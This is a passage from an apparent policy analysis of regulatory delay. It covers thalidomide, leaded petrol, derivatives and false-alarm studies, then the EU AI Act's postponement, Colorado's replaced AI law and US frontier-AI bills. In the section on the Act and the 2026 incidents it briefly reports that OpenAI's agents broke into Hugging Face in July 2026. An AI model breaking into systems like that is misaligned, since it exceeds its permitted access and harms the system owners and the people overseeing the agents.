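Thalidomide tested this system more than twenty years later. Grünenthal began selling the drug in West Germany in October 1957 as a sedative that needed no prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. The American company William S. Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had joined the agency only weeks earlier. She thought the safety evidence was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she asked Merrell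 to show that it was safe in pregnancy. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide that November, after the Hamburg doctor Widukind Lenz connected it to severe birth defects, and Merrell abandoned its application in March 1962.

Thalidomide injured around 10,000 babies worldwide, perhaps half of them in West Germany. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States. West Germany had no national medicines law until 1961, and the law it passed that year only required companies to register their drugs. At West Germany's rate, the United States would have had about 16,000 cases. Approval would probably have led to fewer than that, because Merrell planned to sell the drug by prescription.

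In 1938, lawmakers worried about poisonous solvents gave an official the job of reading the evidence on a drug and the power to keep it off the market until the official was satisfied. That power let the United States stop thalidomide, a danger the lawmakers knew nothing about, without passing a new law, so the lead time was effectively zero. Britain's AI Security Institute still has no such power over AI models.

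The American check still depended partly on luck. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass, and Kelsey was at first worried about nerve damage rather than birth defects. The law also let Merrell give doctors more than two million tablets for "investigation" without the FDA's permission, and some of the American cases came from those tablets. Congress closed this gap in October 1962 by putting drug trials under FDA supervision. It also ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

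### Leaded petrol

In 1922 researchers at General Motors announced that tetraethyl lead stopped the "knock" that limited the power of car engines. That October a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would collect along busy roads. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the director of the division that would have investigated opposed a study, arguing that it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. Gasoline containing the compound went on sale in February 1923.

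Ordinary use of leaded gasoline was a bad test of its safety because low doses of lead harm children's brains slowly and without obvious symptoms. Nobody could have seen the damage by watching drivers or pedestrians. The argument for learning about a technology's risks by using it fails when the harm is slow and hard to see.

The government left much of the research to the companies. General Motors paid for a study by the US Bureau of Mines and gradually gained control of it. The agreement of September 1923 left the bureau relatively free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later its new affiliate, the Ethyl Corporation, asked for and got the right to approve them.

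In October 1924, five workers died and 35 became seriously ill at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that employed 49 people and made the lead additive for petrol. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published reassuring findings, which a Harvard public health professor called inadequate. The manufacturers stopped production for more than nine months in 1925 while a federal committee studied the question. In January 1926 the committee found no good reason for a ban, but warned that harm might appear after longer use and asked the government to keep investigating.

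The government did not follow this advice. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the industry and the scientists it paid did almost all the research for several decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. The US Environmental Protection Agency began limiting lead in petrol in 1973 and cut the permitted amount to almost nothing in January 1986. A complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. According to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), it took two years to put lead into petrol and roughly 60 to get it out. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates Europe's ban to 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

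At its peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol put about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year in both the United States and Europe. Average blood lead levels in young American children fell by about three-quarters between the late 1970s and around 1990. Companies also stopped using lead in paint and food cans in this period, so the reduction in leaded petrol explains only part of the drop.

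Delay was especially harmful here because cars did not need lead. The European Environment Agency reports that an equally effective alcohol additive was available in 1925 and that experts considered it cleaner. But fuel needed far more alcohol than lead to get the same effect, so using alcohol would have cost more.

### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Companies can trade derivatives on an exchange or privately ("over the counter"). By the end of 1998, these private contracts had a face value of about $80 trillion worldwide, and no American regulator could see who owed what to whom.

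In a paper published in May 1998, Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether the over-the-counter derivatives market needed rules on disclosure, record-keeping and capital, but she proposed none. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected the same day, partly because they feared the questions would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal. In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge positions in derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a $3.6 billion rescue by its creditors. A month later, Congress barred Born's commission from writing new rules until the following spring.

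The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 went further by removing most private derivatives between large institutions from the commission's authority and stopping states from applying their gambling laws to them. By mid-2008 such contracts had a face value of more than $670 trillion. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it tied to mortgages, without setting aside enough money to pay. When the value of that debt fell in September 2008, AIG's customers demanded cash, and the Federal Reserve lent the company $85 billion to prevent its collapse.

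Congress reversed course in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. From March 2013, dealers had to put common contracts through clearing houses, which stand between the two sides and collect money in advance to cover losses.

Experts disagree about how much derivatives contributed to the crisis. A majority of the official inquiry commission concluded in 2011 that they had contributed significantly, while dissenting members put more weight on the housing bubble or on government housing policy. Banks also lost heavily on ordinary mortgages, which no rule on derivatives would have prevented. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that disclosure and capital rules would probably have exposed or limited AIG's promises. Born's paper was a request for information, so Congress blocked a step that would have helped it learn whether it needed to act.

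| Case | First serious warning | First rule | Effective rule | Harm in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1817 | State law, 1826; federal law, 1838 | 1852 | 1,557 deaths on western rivers in 1839–1852 alone |
| Medicines | 1933 | 1906, on labels and purity | 1938; trials and proof of benefit, 1962 | More than 100 deaths in 1937 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Local bans, 1924, later lifted; federal limits, 1973 | 1986 | Lead exposure of several generations of children |
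| Private derivatives | 1998 | 2010 | 2013 | AIG's rescue and a disputed share of the 2008 crisis |

### How inaction hardens

Companies invest on the assumption that no rule is coming. Carmakers designed more powerful engines around leaded petrol, and refiners came to rely on lead to improve their fuel cheaply. A ban in 1923 would have affected a product sold in only a few places. By the 1970s, regulators had to give refiners years to change their plants and drivers years to replace their cars.

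Users also come to depend on the product, and they often attract more sympathy than its makers. Airlines and manufacturers, for example, use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in fuel prices or interest rates. When Congress regulated the market, it let many such companies stay outside the clearing houses. The market's face value had also grown more than eightfold in ten years, so the 2013 rule had to cover much more than one written in 1998 would have.

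An unregulated industry can use its growing profits to defend its position. Pixel Envy's *The Best Time to Regulate A.I. Is Today* describes how companies often argue first that their technology is too new for rules and later that rules would destroy jobs. Companies may also control the evidence, as they did for decades with lead. But industries do not always resist regulation. By 1852 many western steamboat owners wanted a new inspection system, partly because the government would pay for it.

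Better evidence does not necessarily end the delay. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats a conclusion from the agency's earlier case studies, that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. The steamboat case supports this conclusion, since Philadelphia's engineers had named two of the main remedies by 1817. The conclusion fits lead less well, because officials in 1926 did not know what low doses would do.

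Finally, a law can prolong delay by removing the power to regulate. Before 2000, Born's commission could at least arguably regulate private derivatives, but afterwards it needed a new statute to do so. A federal law that displaced state AI laws without replacing them would have a similar effect.

### Regulatory debt

Where no suitable law exists, officials stretch an old one, as the FDA did with the word "elixir" in 1937 and the Commerce Department did with export controls in 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart base their idea of regulatory debt on "technical debt", a term the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 to explain to his boss why his team kept rewriting its code. A quick fix gets a product out sooner, but each later feature takes more work to add. Eventually the team must rebuild the foundations before it can make progress.

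They trace much of the American debt to privacy law. In 1973 a government advisory committee proposed banning secret databases, letting people see and correct their records, and allowing organisations to use data only for the purpose for which they had collected it. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. Later laws dealt with one industry or scandal at a time. For example, Congress protected video rental records in 1988 after a reporter obtained those of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. When business moved online in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices.

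This history matters for AI because developers depend on markets that Congress never properly regulated. They train models on data from websites and data brokers, rent computers from cloud companies and reach customers through search engines and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart therefore think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but will leave many problems unaddressed. They want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

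Ramzanali and Lenhart's account of the problem is more convincing than their remedy. An agency with so many duties would face more opposition in Congress than a narrow AI law, and even the CFPB needed two years to bring its first public case. Cunningham thought some debt was acceptable for the sake of a working product, and Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that any one of the current measures may be better than nothing. A narrow law could cover the most urgent dangers while Congress argues about the agency, but if it seems to work, there may be less pressure to replace it.

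### The study of false alarms

Accounts of late regulation are a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that proved right. The best-known collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 cases, all of late action. The editors asked the author of each case when the first credible warning came, what officials did, what losses resulted from their action or inaction, and what others could learn from it. The editors also invited industry to send examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

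The second volume, in 2013, tried to fill this gap. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) drew on an earlier analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The 2007 paper collected 88 alleged false alarms from interviews and published criticism of regulation, most of them from a handful of sources. It counted an alarm as false only if officials had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. To judge this, the researchers looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews and then at journal articles.

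Only four of the 88 met the definition:

- In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return as severely as the year before.
- From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
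- US regulators were slow to allow companies to kill germs in food with radiation.

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. For another third, including a possible link between mobile phones and brain tumours, the evidence was still uncertain. Most of the rest were either alarms that no regulator had acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, or cases where critics had considered only part of the risk.

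The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought it would take too long to distribute once an epidemic began. The government vaccinated 40 million people, then stopped in December after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. It spent more than $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on lawsuits. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong, given what officials knew and how many people a pandemic might have killed.

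Researchers who studied regulatory false alarms conclude that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their study labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and some ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He argues that researchers using such criteria would find few false alarms even if many existed.

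The share of false alarms depends heavily on the uncertain cases. If about 29 alarms were real and four were false, 12 percent of the settled cases were false. If half of the 29 or so uncertain cases also proved false, the share would rise to about 30 percent. Neither figure measures how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 were a list of complaints rather than a sample of rules. The study is good evidence that critics' favourite examples were weak. It cannot support the agency's claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, because the missed warnings were also chosen by editors and advisers rather than sampled.

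Mazur used a fairer sample, 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, and judged them with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones at the time, such as who first raised the alarm and how the media covered it. He did not choose cases by how they ended, but his sample still includes only warnings that drew enough attention to leave a record.

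The study's definition also makes some mistakes almost impossible to find. A ban stops the use that would have shown a product to be safe, so the "high confidence" that the definition requires may never be reached. The benefits lost to caution are hard to count for the same reason. Doctors could count the children whom thalidomide injured, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a missing drug had reached the market. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the 1962 drug amendments had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching Americans each year. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries.

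## Two early AI laws that were postponed

The European Union and the US state of Colorado both passed broad AI laws in 2024, when few governments had one. Both later postponed duties that companies had been preparing to meet. The EU kept most of its law and can now enforce part of it, while Colorado replaced its law without ever enforcing it.

### From uses to models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and based its rules on how AI is used. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. It set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Companies that supply these systems would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most other AI would face few duties or none.

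OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the member governments were still working on the draft. The model behind a chatbot has no single use, so it did not fit the draft's categories. Negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

Under the added rules, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts drafted a code of practice on how to comply. It came out in July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it,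 but Meta refused.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties as part of a package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

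| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
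| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and leaves technical standards to spell out what that means. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards, and they missed the April 2025 deadline. Many member governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the duties. The recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) give these two delays as the main reasons for postponing the duties, and add that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

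Lawmakers were also under pressure to help European companies compete. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large companies publicly asked for a two-year pause. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) describes the Commission's proposal as a deregulatory response to growing geopolitical competition. Besides the delay, the Omnibus narrows the definition of a "safety component", weakens a duty to train staff in AI, and moves machinery from the Act's high-risk rules to the EU's separate machinery law. Late standards explain the delay, but competitiveness better explains these other changes.

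The model rules could start on time because they needed much less preparation. They apply to a small number of developers, a single office enforces them, and the code of practice could substitute for formal standards. The high-risk duties apply to many more companies and depend on authorities in 27 countries. As a result, the part of the Act that lawmakers designed to outlast changes in technology was postponed, while the part most closely tied to one kind of technology started on schedule.

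In mid-2024, before the delay, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts. The experts broadly agreed that keeping AI law up to date would depend more on how it was implemented and enforced than on its technical details or scope. The delay fits that view. But only two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry, and companies might have put more weight on how the rules were written.

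The first high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the 2021 proposal, which is not much less than the seven years and nine months OSHA takes on average for a safety standard. A government that plans its timetable around when a feared capability might arrive therefore has to allow time for writing standards as well as for passing the statute.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act. When negotiators agreed on it in 2023, outside analysts estimated that only a few models, including GPT-4, exceeded it.

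If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a threshold set at the frontier in 2023 would be one sixty-fourth of the frontier by 2026 and would cover many more models. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses when answering, which is one reason Leicht criticizes each version of the Act for targeting a passing stage of the technology. He adds that pre-release duties became confusing once developers started releasing models in frequent small steps.

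The Commission can correct some of this without a new law. It can change the threshold, add other measures of capability, and classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the category. The Commission can also add or remove high-risk uses within the areas the Act lists, such as employment and education. Changes to the threshold or the list of high-risk uses take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

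The Commission cannot rewrite the Act's basic definitions, such as those of an AI system or a general-purpose model. It can publish guidance on what they mean, as it did for general-purpose models in July 2025, but guidance does not bind the courts. The Commission also cannot ban a new practice, add a high-risk area or set a new start date. The EU had to pass a full law, the Omnibus, to redefine "safety component" and ban the sexual-image systems.

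Leicht's criticism is therefore stronger against the choice of what to regulate than against the number 10²⁵. If models stop being the right thing to regulate, the Commission will need Parliament and the member governments to agree on a new law. They agreed on the Omnibus in about eight months, but the approaching August deadline and pressure from industry hurried them. A change that industry opposed would probably take longer.

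### The Act and the incidents of 2026

A defender of the Act can reply to Leicht that an imperfect law still created institutions before Europe needed them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU already had an AI Office, developers were legally required to report serious incidents, and the Commission would be able to start imposing fines in three weeks. Britain had a more experienced testing body but no power to compel anyone, and the United States had no federal reporting law. If the EU had waited for the technology to settle, it would have had to start writing its law that summer.

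The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but also strengthened the AI Office. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot. It can order access to these systems, inspect and seal business premises, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. But its inspectors can enter only premises inside the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work in the United States.

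More seriously, the Act may not apply to incidents like the one in July. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argued in September that the Act generally covers neither models used only for internal research nor testing done before a product goes on sale. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huijts adds that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does little to fill this gap, because an internal model is not part of a platform's service.

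The gap may be narrower than that. One of the Act's recitals states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and developers that sign the code of practice promise to assess risks during development as well as at release. But a recital cannot override the Act's binding articles, and a company can leave the code. Because the exclusion is part of a definition, the Commission cannot remove it on its own.

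The reply to Leicht is still partly right, because extending an existing reporting duty to internal models would be less work than creating an office, a duty and a system of fines from nothing. But the Act assumes that harm begins when a product reaches the market, and the 2026 incidents began before that point.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, housing, a loan or another important service. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A court would presume that they had done so if they met a list of requirements, as Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Companies that used the systems had to run a risk management programme and tell people when they used AI to make such a decision. They also had to assess each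 system's impact every year and within 90 days of a change, according to HR Dive. The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 but wrote to lawmakers that he worried a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and competition (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Earlier that month, he had said he was comfortable with the bill because the long wait before it took effect would leave "ample time for any improvements". A state technology association called the process rushed and complained that the definition of AI could cover all software. Consumer advocates objected that enforcement was weak and the exemption for small businesses too broad. A similar bill in Connecticut failed that year, reportedly after its governor threatened a veto.

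Less than a month after signing the law, Polis promised to rewrite it. He made the promise in a joint letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez (State of Colorado, 2024). They wanted a narrower definition of AI, more focus on developers than on small companies that use their software, and investigations after the fact instead of disclosure in advance. They also wanted the right of appeal to be a right to complain to the attorney general. They said they were open to delaying the law to keep it consistent with other states' rules.

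Legislators could not agree on the changes in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, partly because he expected the law to be expensive for state and local government. The session drew four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reported that negotiations between Democrats, technology companies, consumer groups and unions collapsed after five days. Legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026 instead. Business Law Today saw this as a defeat for the technology lobby because the law had survived intact, though it lasted less than nine months longer.

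### The replacement

By spring 2026, President Trump had issued an executive order challenging state AI laws, and Elon Musk's company xAI was challenging Colorado's in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Meanwhile, a task force convened by Governor Polis had spent months on a new framework. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement law based largely on the task force's recommendations.

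The repeal does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so the old duties seem to have formally started on 30 June 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that Weiser had said he would not enforce them that summer, so they had no practical effect.

The new law drops the duty of care against discrimination. It also removes the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, which *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) calls two of the most burdensome requirements. It covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI, and excludes tools such as calculators and spell-checkers.

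The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to tell people before it uses such technology to influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell their customers about a system's intended uses and known limits. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, and a developer cannot use a contract to pass its own liability for discrimination to its customers.

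The new law differs from what the three politicians proposed in June 2024. It has the narrower definition they wanted, but the companies that use the technology still have most of the duties, including disclosure in advance, and people can still ask the company itself for a review. The law also has no general exemption for small businesses, so consumer advocates gained something from the two years of argument.

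The attorney general must write detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and can clarify when a system "materially" influences a decision, so Colorado can adjust an important part of the law without another vote. But legislators gave his department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. Until 2030, the department must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. As of May, xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

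### What was lost and kept

Both laws imposed costs before they gave the protection lawmakers had promised. Companies that hired staff and redesigned products for the original dates spent money earlier than they needed to or, in Colorado, wasted some of it. Competitors that waited did better, and companies may take the next deadline less seriously. In the break-even rule, e is zero because a duty that has not started prevents no harm, but part of the cost K has already been paid.

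Europe's delay will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a company that begins selling hiring software in November 2027 may never have to meet them. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The delay gives suppliers 16 more months to put exempt systems on sale. The exemption will matter less if, as seems likely, suppliers redesign AI software more often than machinery.

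Europe kept much more of its law than Colorado did. Its first bans, its rules for AI models and its AI Office survived, and lawmakers added new bans and powers. Colorado kept rights to notice, correction and human review, but only for decisions made from January 2027, 11 months after the stronger 2024 law was supposed to start. Colorado might have passed these rights in 2026 without the 2024 law, but that law set a deadline that forced industry and consumer groups to keep negotiating.

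Neither law became locked in as the Locomotive Acts did. Colorado took two years to replace its law, and Europe took eight months from proposal to amendment. The delays before the duties began made the laws easier to change, since few companies yet depended on the rules and no courts had interpreted them. A long delay before a law starts therefore offers some protection against lock-in, but it also gives opponents time to organise.

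Europe's postponement was a normal correction of a badly planned timetable. Lawmakers had fixed the start date before the standards existed, and enforcing duties that nobody had yet explained would have helped few people. The Commission first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead, so the same problem could recur in December 2027 if the standards are still late.

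Colorado's case is closer to a failure. The governor signed a law that he already wanted to change, and legislators used the time before it took effect to continue arguing about it. When they first postponed the law, they changed only its effective date.

In both places, lawmakers changed the rules without seeing how they worked. The NIH, by contrast, loosened its DNA guidelines after experiments suggested the danger was small. Nobody had comparable evidence that AI hiring tools discriminate less than legislators had feared, or that impact assessments fail to catch discrimination. The lawmakers relied on forecasts of cost and on complaints from the companies the rules would cover. Those complaints were often reasonable, particularly about missing standards and vague definitions, but Colorado dropped its impact assessments without learning whether they would have helped anyone.

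## Political windows and backlash in the United States

Lawmakers in Europe and Colorado passed broad AI laws early and then had to rework them. In September 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an early bill on frontier models. By mid-2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed narrower laws on the same subject, while the White House and much of the industry wanted federal law to override them. SB 1047 may have helped bring about the new laws, the resistance to them, or both.

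### Kingdon's policy windows

The standard account of why some proposals become law is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on about 250 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that three processes run largely independently. Problems gain attention through a disaster, a worrying statistic or a flood of complaints. Specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and a law can pass.

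Kingdon found that advocates often have a favourite solution and wait for a problem that suits it, while officials seldom start with a problem and search for the best solution. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, presented it first as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and later to energy shortages. A political window closes when attention moves on, sympathetic officials leave, or people feel they have dealt with the problem. Legislators who begin drafting only after a disaster may finish after people have lost interest.

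Advocates can make the three conditions coincide more often by always having a proposal ready. If each condition holds a quarter of the time, independently of the others, all three coincide 1/64 of the time. With a proposal always ready, they coincide 1/16 of the time, four times as often. This estimate is rough because the conditions affect one another. For example, a disaster can also change the public mood.

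Kingdon also described a long "softening up", in which speeches, hearings and failed bills get legislators used to an idea, so a failed bill can still help a later one. But his theory explains laws better than it predicts them, because observers often decide that a window was open only after a law has passed.

### How an early push can backfire

Two months after the veto, Leicht (2024), then at the think tank KIRA, applied the idea to AI in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. Leicht argues that ChatGPT opened a policy window in late 2022, but that it was too small for what safety advocates attempted. They had public attention, but most of the dangerous capabilities they wanted to regulate did not exist yet. Their proposals therefore imposed paperwork and limits immediately, in return for protection that nobody would notice for years.

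Such a proposal gives opponents a reason to organise, and they stay organised. Leicht observes that many critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it even after its author made substantial concessions. He expected them to be more effective next time, because they would already know one another and which arguments worked.

Early warnings can also damage advocates' credibility. Advocates usually hedge their forecasts, but Leicht thinks the hedges get lost in short meetings and press coverage, and people remember the frightening scenario. His example is AI-assisted biological weapons. Some decision makers came away believing the danger was more urgent than it was, and advocates lost credibility when early studies found little effect.

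A quiet period is only weak evidence against a forecast of a small risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an attack within two years at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, and a legislator thinks each equally likely to be right. If two years pass without an attack, the legislator's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50 to about 48 percent. But a legislator who remembers being told that an attack was coming will dismiss the first forecaster altogether.

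Finally, advocates need allies, but they also take on those allies' opponents. In Europe, safety groups that wanted rules for general-purpose models ended up defending the whole AI Act alongside a civil society coalition that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI and protect jobs. When voters associate an issue with one side, it becomes harder to pass legislation on it while the other side governs.

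### From SB 1047 to three state laws

SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to California's attorney general, who could hold them liable if their models caused harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have needed a way to turn those models off. The state Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9 on 28 August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, while the Chamber of Commerce and other groups pressed for a veto.

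In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He objected to choosing models for regulation by their cost and size, which could miss small, dangerous models and burden harmless uses of large ones. He wanted rules based on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

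When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he also announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener used it to expand a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

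*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) traces SB 53's approach to the expert report. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, helped lead the expert group, so he has some interest in the report's reputation, but SB 53 plainly resembles the report.

SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, makes developers report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It left out the substantive rules in SB 1047, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

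New York dropped a similar ban from its RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, before California had passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which goes further than California's law by requiring independent audits.

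### The drive to override state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, advanced over the same period. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, Broadband Breakfast reports. The margin exaggerates how united the senators were, because an attempt at compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it.

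After Congress declined to restrict state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order cancelled no state laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump issued it.

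The administration also pressured Republican legislators. In February 2026 it wrote to the Utah Senate that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it but died in the Senate. That June, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5 percent of the vote in a primary.

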